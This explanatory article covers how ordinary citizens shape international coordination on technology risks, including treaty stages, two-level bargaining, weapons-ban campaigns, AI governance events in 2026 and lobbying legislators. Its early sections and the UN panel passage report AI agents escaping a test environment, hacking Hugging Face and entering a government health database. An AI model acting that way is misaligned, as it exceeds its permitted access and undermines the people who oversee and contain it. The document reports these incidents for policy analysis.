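# How Ordinary Citizens Contribute to International Coordination on Emerging Technology Risks

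## How governments coordinate on technology risks and where citizens can act

In international coordination on technology risks, governments adjust how they respond to a shared danger. They may sign a treaty, issue a joint declaration, adopt a common technical standard or pass similar laws at home. Governments have coordinated on nuclear tests, chemical weapons, substances that destroy the ozone layer and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Diplomats, ministers and technical advisers do most of the work. Non-specialists, who have neither expertise in the technology nor formal power over policy on it, also take part as voters, petitioners, protesters, litigants, customers and witnesses. Many of them act through civil society, the organised groups outside government and business such as charities, unions, churches and campaign groups.

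### Why risks that cross borders need coordination

A technology run by one company in one country can still do harm abroad. In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, broke out of a test environment at the American company OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University mentions both incidents in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), its review of that September's meetings at the United Nations (UN). Australian voters have little direct say over how an American company tests and deploys its systems, so their government has to seek restraint from others.

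Coordination is difficult because each government gains from the restraint of others and is tempted to skip its own. Suppose two states can each hold back from a risky activity. A state that holds back gives up benefits worth 3 and reduces the shared danger by an amount worth 2 to each state. If both hold back, each gains 4 and loses 3, ending 1 ahead. If only one does, it ends 1 behind and the other gains 2. If neither does, both stay at zero. Whatever the other state chooses, a government does better by 1 if it continues the activity (2 against 1, or 0 against −1), yet both would prefer joint restraint to none.

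International agreements change what governments gain or lose by cooperating. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Inspections reduce a government's fear that it alone is keeping its word. Citizens can give a government another reason to keep a promise if it expects to lose votes or face lawsuits for breaking it.

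When more than two states are involved, much depends on whether the pivotal states join, meaning those without which an agreement would do little to reduce the risk. For the most capable AI models, the United States and China are the obvious candidates. The example also assumes that both governments expect to gain from joint restraint. US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever masters AI first wins, as Kovac reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). Better inspections will not be enough to persuade a leader who values winning that race above reducing a shared danger. Campaigners would first have to change the leader's view of the risk or make ignoring it more politically damaging.

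### The life of an agreement

A treaty passes through many hands before it binds anyone, and an outsider who approaches the wrong ones wastes the effort.

| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting on the agenda | Heads of government, ministers, heads of international bodies | Publicise harms and incidents; ask elected representatives to raise the issue |
| Mandate (the terms of the talks) | Member states of a forum, under its voting rules | Press the foreign ministry over scope; find a friendly state to sponsor a proposal |
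| Negotiation | Diplomats, on instructions from their capitals | Lobby the ministries that write the instructions; attend through an accredited group |
| Signature | Head of government or a minister | Ask leaders for a public commitment and a date |
| Ratification | Usually the legislature; in some states the cabinet | Contact legislators, give evidence, campaign in elections |
| Implementation | Legislators, regulators, courts, companies | Comment on draft rules, bring court cases, use purchasing power |
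| Monitoring | Inspectors, treaty bodies, other states | Report breaches; compare official reports with what people see |
| Withdrawal | Usually the executive, sometimes with the legislature | Demand a parliamentary vote; campaign during any notice period |

Governments negotiate in forums, which are bodies or conferences with their own membership and voting rules. Some forums decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. The mandate governments agree on limits what a body they create can do. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under its terms, given in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military uses. The panel can therefore describe a danger but cannot recommend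 a treaty to deal with it, and it has no remit over autonomous weapons, which diplomats discuss in a separate forum.

When a government signs a treaty, it accepts the text and agrees not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. Ratification is the domestic step that binds the state. In the United States, it requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States, have all ratified it. Because Clinton already supported the treaty, Americans who wanted it ratified in 1999 had more reason to write to their senators than to the White House.

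A state may ratify an agreement without having the means to carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of the 24 did better on institutions than on technical evaluation or checking compliance. The sample does not represent the world, and public information may miss what governments do in private. A pledge to share incident reports means little in a country where nobody collects them, and citizens can press their own governments to set up reporting systems without waiting for a treaty.

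Governments can also leave international agreements. The United States has twice pulled out of the Paris Agreement on climate change, as Kovac noted, so a campaign that succeeds under one government may have to make its case again under the next.

Governments often coordinate without a treaty. A joint declaration is quick because it does not need ratification, but it creates no legal duty. It also leaves campaigners without a parliamentary vote to organise around. They can still publicly hold leaders to their commitments and ask legislators to turn those commitments into national law.

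### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, a 1988 article by the American political scientist Robert Putnam, is the best-known account of how domestic politics shapes international deals. Putnam described a negotiator as playing a two-level game, with foreign counterparts at one table and, at the other, the legislators, parties, ministries and interest groups whose consent the deal needs at home. He called the set of agreements that a government could get accepted at home its "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

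In a hypothetical negotiation, two states are trying to agree on a cap on a hazardous activity, with today's level set at 100. State A can ratify a cap of 60 or lower. State B, where the industry is large, can ratify only a cap of 70 or higher, so no cap is acceptable to both. If a campaign in B then wins over enough legislators to lower B's minimum to 55, both states can ratify any cap from 55 to 60. The table shows how further changes affect the same two states.

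| What happens at home | A can ratify | B can ratify | Caps open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 or lower | 70 or higher | None |
| Campaign in B for a stricter cap | 60 or lower | 55 or higher | 55 to 60 |
| Industry in B then recovers some ground | 60 or lower | 59 or higher | 59 to 60 |
| Industry in B recovers more ground | 60 or lower | 65 or higher | None |
| Industry in B stays weak, but campaigners in A insist on a much stricter cap | 52 or lower | 55 or higher | None |

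When industry in B pushes the minimum back up to 59, a deal is still possible, and B's negotiator gets better terms. The negotiator can truthfully tell A's diplomats that B's legislature will reject anything lower, so A has to settle close to the laxest cap it can accept. Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling the point that opposition at home can help a negotiator abroad, as long as it leaves terms both sides can accept, which a minimum of 65 does not.

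The campaigners in A want a stricter cap, as the campaigners in B did, but they destroy the agreement. If they had stopped at 57, the range would have run from 55 to 57 and they would have secured a tighter treaty than before. To judge this well, they would need to know roughly what B's legislature would accept, which outsiders seldom know and governments have reasons to exaggerate.

Real negotiations are too complicated to reduce to a single number, because governments trade concessions on one subject for gains on another and misread each other's legislatures. Putnam distinguished a government that chooses to break its word from one that cannot get its deal ratified. The latter happened to Clinton. Putnam also observed that the chief negotiator has something close to a veto, because a president who dislikes an agreement can decline to submit it, no matter how many legislators would vote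 for it. In that case, enlarging the win-set has no effect until citizens persuade or replace the leader.

Foreign demands can also shift opinion at home. Putnam's main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its domestic oil prices rise. In each country, a faction that already favoured the measure was losing the argument until the other government's demand helped it win. But outside pressure can backfire if voters resent it and unite behind their government.

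### Pressure from abroad and the spread of norms

Putnam's account suits countries where domestic groups can block or reward a government. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes a "boomerang pattern" that groups use when their own government ignores them. The group passes information to allies abroad, those allies press their own governments or an international body, and these press the group's government. After the 1976 coup in Argentina, relatives of people abducted by the military appealed to the authorities without success. Exiles and Amnesty International carried their testimony abroad, the US government cut military aid, and the junta eventually let in inspectors from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

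Whether the pattern works depends on the issue and the target. Keck and Sikkink argued that networks do best on issues involving bodily harm to vulnerable people, where a short and clear chain leads from the harm to someone responsible. The target must also be open to pressure, because it needs aid or trade or because its leaders have made promises that activists can quote back at them. Emerging technologies often fit these conditions poorly, since the worst harm may not have happened yet and the chain from a laboratory's decision to an injured person may be long. Pivotal states are also hard to pressure, because few governments can credibly threaten to withhold something that the United States or China needs. The pattern may work better on middle-sized states, whose governments can then speak in support at an international forum.

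Some governments change course when nobody has threatened them, because expectations around them have changed. A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies ought to behave, whether or not it is law. Martha Finnemore and Sikkink traced its life cycle in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998):

- Emergence: committed individuals and groups, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first set of governments.
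- Cascade: past a tipping point other governments follow quickly, often for the sake of reputation and with little new pressure at home.
- Internalisation: officials, professions and courts come to follow the norm as routine, and few people still argue about it.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of the world's states, and added that a norm also needs the support of the states without which its purpose would fail. Support for a ban on landmines followed this course in 1997. The one-third figure is a pattern drawn from past cases and not a guarantee, since many proposed norms never tip.

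These accounts suggest different targets for an outsider's efforts. By Putnam's reasoning, an American who wants a treaty would try to persuade senators. Someone in a country without competitive elections might do better to seek allies abroad, while a citizen of a small state can help add one more government to an agreement's supporters. Adding a small state helps, but only modestly, because even broad support may do little to reduce the danger without the pivotal states.

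### Where AI coordination stood in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Mentioning AI did not necessarily mean supporting any rule, and the subject had gained attention largely because of insiders and incidents. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting other leaders after warnings from people inside AI companies, as Digi.no reported in *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Støre said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

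On 21 September the UN's scientific panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. It found that the three conditions for such a loss (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system. It warned that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling" and that a local failure could spread across borders, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle, and they criticised the panel's own opacity. The dispute matters to non-specialists because it affects the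 choice of remedy, and far more people can campaign for a law that makes companies pay for damage than can judge a training method.

The same day, Finland and Norway launched a declaration with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (The Hague Insider, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 a day later, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) put it at 22 by 24 September. In the declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification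 and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two countries are about 11 per cent of the UN's membership, well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's third, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the momentum but also demanded licensing, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to AI that improves itself.

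The next day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports both his speech and the UN secretary-general's appeal, hours earlier, for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to Aguirre, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face called there for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

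Yet American officials were already talking to China. Roytburg described the two countries' first AI dialogue in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), and by 26 September both governments had announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text kept "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Putnam's terms, the deals Trump would accept seemed to include narrow arrangements with one rival but not a global institution. In 2026, citizens could therefore realistically campaign for an incident hotline but not for a world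 regulator.

On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models and publishing non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository, which would give outsiders something to check. Four civil society bodies also signed, all of them expert organisations without a mass membership. All six governments except France had been on the September list at its launch.

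On 19 November, Trump again opposed global rules at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Citizens of either country would struggle to hold their government to a promise made public through an official's interview, because they cannot point to an agreed definition of "involved" or to anyone responsible for checking.

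## Choosing a demand and the forum to bring it to

Campaigners sometimes write demands as vague as the promise Trump and Xi reportedly made about military AI. A minister can agree that AI should be safe and then change nothing. A campaign therefore has to decide early what it wants and which body to ask. Each choice limits the other, because a forum's voting rules affect how strong its agreements can be.

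### What makes a demand usable

Four tests help to separate a demand that people can campaign on from a general wish:

- A stranger can repeat it. Most supporters hear a demand second-hand, and detail drops out on the way. The American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s asked both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, which a volunteer could explain on a doorstep.
- A named body can grant it. Nobody can vote on "the world must act", but foreign ministries can vote on a resolution that convenes a UN conference.
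- Outsiders can check whether governments comply. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.
- Partial steps towards it exist. The 1963 treaty was one, and governments adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996. A campaign that will accept only the whole has no use for a sympathetic government that can deliver half.

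A demand that is easy to repeat is often hard to check, because inspectors need definitions and thresholds that are too long for a slogan. Some campaigns keep two texts, a slogan for the public and a draft treaty for diplomats, but people who joined for the slogan may reject the compromises in the draft. The four tests also do not assess whether a demand is wise, so a harmful policy could pass all of them.

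### A strong agreement or a broad one

Campaigners often have to choose between a strong agreement that the pivotal states refuse to join and a weak one that they accept. Suppose a hazardous activity in ten states creates 100 units of risk, and two pivotal states account for 80 of them. A ban by the other eight would remove 20 units, while a one-quarter cut by all ten would remove 25, so the weak agreement reduces risk slightly more. If the pivotal states account for only 50 units, the ban removes 50 and the cut still removes 25. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, which puts AI closer to the first case.

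The arithmetic leaves out what happens after an agreement is made. Governments can tighten a weak agreement, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 they agreed to halve the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and three years later to phase them out. But governments can also treat a weak agreement as proof that they have dealt with the problem. A strong agreement may attract new members as the norm spreads, or its membership may stay limited to states that never meant to do what it forbids.

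The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments arises mainly when every member must adopt the same policy. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which made it easier for them to join without weakening the rules for everyone else.

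States outside an agreement's core may also be able to withhold access to their markets. Aguirre asked every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A government with no AI industry could do that without waiting for the United States or China, although its citizens would lose access to those companies' products and a small market would give it little leverage.

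Under a consensus rule, the pivotal states can insist on weak terms or block an agreement altogether. Under majority voting, the other states can agree on strong terms but cannot make the pivotal states sign. Two campaigns against weapons each took one of these routes.

### Nuclear weapons: leaving the consensus forums

When the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, was founded in 2007, nuclear-armed states could block almost anything in disarmament talks. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN-linked forum for negotiating disarmament treaties, decides by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the mid-1990s. Its members drafted the 1996 nuclear test ban, but India blocked it, and Australia had to take it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which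 most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, also decide by consensus.

ICAN and friendly governments bypassed both. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, a subject on which survivors and doctors could speak with at least as much authority as military strategists. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene negotiations on a ban. The negotiating conference could take decisions by vote, so no single state could block a treaty. Every nuclear-armed state stayed away from the negotiations, but on 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

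The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. About 45,000 Dutch people had signed a citizens' initiative for a ban, which obliged parliament to debate the subject, and parliament then pushed a reluctant government to attend. The government still did not accept the result and cast the only vote against it.

The treaty, in force since 2021, prohibits its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, among other things. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, more than half the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report on the opening of the treaty's first review conference. At the conference, Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, rejected the idea that anyone can manage such weapons responsibly. Supporters argue that the treaty closed a legal gap, because earlier treaties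 had banned biological and chemical weapons outright but not nuclear weapons, and that it stigmatises nuclear weapons even in countries that keep them. ICAN also points to banks and pension funds that have stopped financing companies that make nuclear weapons.

The parties can do some useful work without the nuclear powers. On 4 December 2026 they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026), but they put off creating a trust fund. The states that carried out most of the tests have not joined the treaty, so it does not oblige them to pay. The parties also condemned the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, the doctrine that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attack (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

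The United States, Britain and France rejected the treaty on the day of its adoption. They said they did not intend to ever join, and argued that a ban that ignores the security concerns behind deterrence cannot eliminate a single weapon. Other critics fear that the treaty draws effort away from the NPT, or that it puts more pressure on democracies, where campaigners can organise, than on Russia or China. The treaty also postpones the decision on which authority would verify that a nuclear-armed state had disarmed.

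So far the critics are right about warheads. More than 12,000 remain, and Khalilur Rahman, the General Assembly's president, told the review conference that the total is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. War and rivalry between the great powers explain much of this, and blaming the ban would be unfair, but there is little sign that the ban slowed the trend. Most of its parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. The strongest remaining argument for the ban is that it stigmatizes nuclear weapons, but stigma could take decades to affect a government that relies on deterrence, if it ever does.

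### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years in Geneva

Campaign groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, concentrated on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty under which governments negotiate separate protocols on particular weapons. The CCW's 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. Working through the CCW keeps the leading military powers in the talks, but because decisions require consensus, any of them can block an agreement. Stop Killer Robots also worked in the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and three voted against, but discussion of a treaty text remained in the CCW in Geneva.

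At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and much of the account concerns closed meetings.

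| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
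| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Governments adopted the last version. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the CCW's members will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. They have not agreed that it will prohibit any weapon, and either Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol. The US delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

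Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that was true, campaigners in the corridors could not have changed the delegation's position that night. Only ministry officials in Moscow could have changed the instructions, and Russians have little freedom to campaign there.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it but acknowledged that people might view it pessimistically. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the 2017 treaty and later founded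 Lex International, accused the conference of putting the problem off for two more years.

Løvold concluded that states which want binding rules must now seek them outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines left the same convention for the Ottawa process in the 1990s, and a majority vote in the General Assembly could start a similar negotiation on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia, two of the leading developers, would probably stay out, which would leave them free to continue. A treaty without them might still restrain more behaviour than the nuclear ban has, because far more countries could build or buy autonomous weapons than nuclear ones, and no equivalent of the NPT already stops them.

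Staying has a drawback that is harder to measure. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used to a limited extent in conflict zones. Each year of talks gives armies more time to buy such weapons and plan around them, which will make their governments less willing to give the weapons up.

### The demands made about AI in 2025 and 2026

AI campaigners face the same choices but agree less about what they want to stop. Five texts published since September 2025 range from a single sentence to a draft treaty.

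In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the shortest, its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 800 people signed at its launch, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 others had signed by the end of the year. Anyone can repeat the demand, but it does not specify who should impose the ban or who would decide that scientists agree and the public consents. National bills to ban superintelligence would at least give supporters a legislature to petition.

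The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organisations had taken a different approach a month earlier. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released as world leaders gathered at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them to do. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state or government, as did more than 70 organisations. The organisers gave examples, such as bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission, but left the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats.

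That openness made the call easier to sign. The organisers said they had also left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which early signatories had found more concrete. They proposed more steps than most campaigns do: a brief by the UN's scientific panel, endorsement at the February 2026 AI summit in India, a UN consultation in July, and then either a General Assembly resolution or a statement by willing states to open treaty talks. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding red lines. The closest they had come was the September declaration led by Finland and Norway.

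*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has a more varied group of supporters. More than two dozen organisations endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Legislators in both American parties have reason to listen to such a broad coalition. The declaration's main aim, keeping humans in charge of AI, is easy to repeat, and a government can endorse it without changing any rule. To turn this broad support into a decision, organisers have to tie the aim to a particular bill or treaty proposal.

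More than 60 organisations and experts went further on 29 September 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium is a temporary halt, and they wanted this one to start at once. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) carries the text, which the Nigerian press freedom group also signed. The signatories want a worldwide stop to the development, deployment and sale of "frontier AI", which they define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans. Governments would also begin negotiating a binding agreement, and investors would pause financing. The halt would end only after five conditions were met:

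- independent assessment and certification of models before release, including working containment and shutdown mechanisms
- disclosure of what companies spend on AI development and on safety, and of serious incidents and failed tests
- a legal duty on companies to prevent human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as self-improvement that outruns containment
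- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

"Stop frontier AI" is a simple slogan, but compliance would be hard to check because people disagree about which models could cause severe harm and may find out only after building one. Conditions such as testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents are more promising as partial steps. The leaders who signed the declaration published by the President of the Republic of Finland also want both, so a campaigner in one of their countries could ask the government to write them into national law, whatever it thinks of a moratorium.

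The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2026), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. Members would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while keeping today's safe applications available.

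This is the only one of the five to set out in detail who must join and how the parties would detect cheating, but hardly anyone could repeat it from memory. The paper also concedes that the political will for it does not exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation, a fixed limit will let dangerous models through.

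| Demand | Easy to repeat | Who could grant it | Can outsiders check it? | Partial steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Yes | Not named | Not without an agreed measure of superintelligence | Few, though national bans would count |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Yes, but people will ask which lines | Governments, through the UN or a group of willing states | Depends on the lines they choose | Several, with dates |
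| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Yes | Depends on the bill or treaty supporters attach to it | Not as a general aim | Any law that increases human control |
| Moratorium call in Media Rights Agenda | Yes | Governments, companies and investors | Hard, because the definition turns on potential harm | The conditions for ending the halt |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No | The United States and China first | Yes, through chips and computation | Chip tracking could come before limits |

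The most precise text, a draft agreement, has four authors, while the vaguest ban has more than 100,000 signatures. The comparison is rough because the public wasn't invited to sign the draft, but the red lines organisers did drop a word to gain signatories. A large number of signatures shows a government that the subject matters to people, but not which compromises they would accept, because signatories were never asked.

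### The case against these demands

When the superintelligence statement appeared, Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, dismissed it as impossible to turn into policy. Defenders of short statements reply that such statements are meant to set a goal, and that lawyers and engineers can work out the definitions once governments accept it. This reply is weaker when the definition itself is in dispute. One reader of the red lines call objected that a ban on self-replicating systems could also cover evolutionary algorithms, harmless programs that copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem. Another answered that copying inside a contained program is very different from a system spreading itself across the internet. Both were right about their own examples, and a treaty would have to distinguish the two cases precisely enough that a company's lawyers could not find a loophole.

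Opponents who see AI as a race argue that a country which stops will hand the lead to a rival. This objection applies most directly to the September moratorium call, whose signatories want companies to stop immediately, before governments have negotiated a way to check on one another. It has less force against Scher and colleagues, whose plan centres on verification and on American and Chinese membership, though getting the two governments to agree would be difficult.

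A halt would also have drawbacks even if every country observed it. More capable models might speed up medical research, so a halt could delay new treatments for patients. Scher and colleagues propose keeping existing applications available, but this would not provide the benefits that only later systems could bring. Whether the delay is worth it depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that. Civil libertarians may also object to the enforcement, because a state that can track every advanced chip and prosecute researchers for forbidden work could misuse those powers.

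Finally, governments may sign an agreement and then cheat. The red lines organisers cited the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as evidence that rivals can agree on binding rules. A reader pointed out that it was a poor model. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of the states responsible for looking after the treaty, ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had asked for verification and enforcement because of it.

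## Persuading elected representatives

A campaign that has chosen a demand and a forum still needs someone in public office to act on it. For most people, the easiest official to reach is their own member of parliament or congress. Legislators rarely negotiate international agreements, but they can make it easier or harder for a government to maintain its position.

### What a legislator can do about an international question

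- Approve or delay a treaty, as US senators can. In Britain the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can hold up ratification by voting against it. In Canada the cabinet ratifies, but Parliament has to pass any new laws that the treaty requires.
- Provide money. Despite the Senate's vote against the nuclear test ban, Congress has since helped to pay for the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations.
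- Question ministers. A written question can push a government to put a position or a date on the record.
- Introduce a bill. A national law can carry out an international commitment or go further than any treaty yet requires.
- Take a public position, for example by signing a letter. This binds nobody, but it lets ministers and colleagues see how much support an idea has.

Constituents get further if they ask for something their own representative is in a position to do. A member of the governing party who would never vote against the prime minister may still be willing to ask a question. An opposition member can introduce a bill to force a debate, knowing it will probably fail.

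### Making a useful contact

Suppose a nurse in Halifax wants Canada to keep the promise it made in Paris in November 2026 to publish findings from AI safety tests in a shared public repository. If she asks her MP to "support AI safety", she will probably get only a polite reply. She could instead ask the MP to submit a written question to the government about when the repository will open and which department is responsible for Canada's part in it. Canadian MPs can ask for an answer within 45 days, so she would know when to write again. A sentence about how her hospital uses AI would show that the subject matters locally. If she attaches the Paris declaration, the MP's assistant can quickly confirm the promise.

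*Contacting your legislator?* (Bergan, 2023) describes an experiment that tested parts of this advice by asking American local politicians to judge an imaginary email about the minimum wage. They rated writers who disagreed with them lower, even on sincerity. But they gave a writer who summarised and cited a study more credit for understanding the issue, and citing the study worked better than only claiming to have read a lot. Because the email was imaginary, the experiment cannot show that a citation changes votes.

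*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a field experiment on meeting requests, run with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In 2013 the group asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives to each meet about a dozen local CREDO members. All the prospective visitors had given money to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only 64 offices, chosen at random. It described the visitors to the other 127 as constituents.

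About 43 per cent of the offices told only that the visitors were constituents offered a meeting, after at most two emails. Most of these meetings were with junior staff, and only three offices (2.4 per cent) offered one with the representative or chief of staff. Among offices told that the visitors were donors, eight (12.5 per cent) did so. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but its true size is uncertain because there were so few senior meetings. The two groups of offices did not clearly differ in how often they offered any meeting, so being a donor mainly helped people see someone more senior. Because the bill never came to a vote, the experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy.

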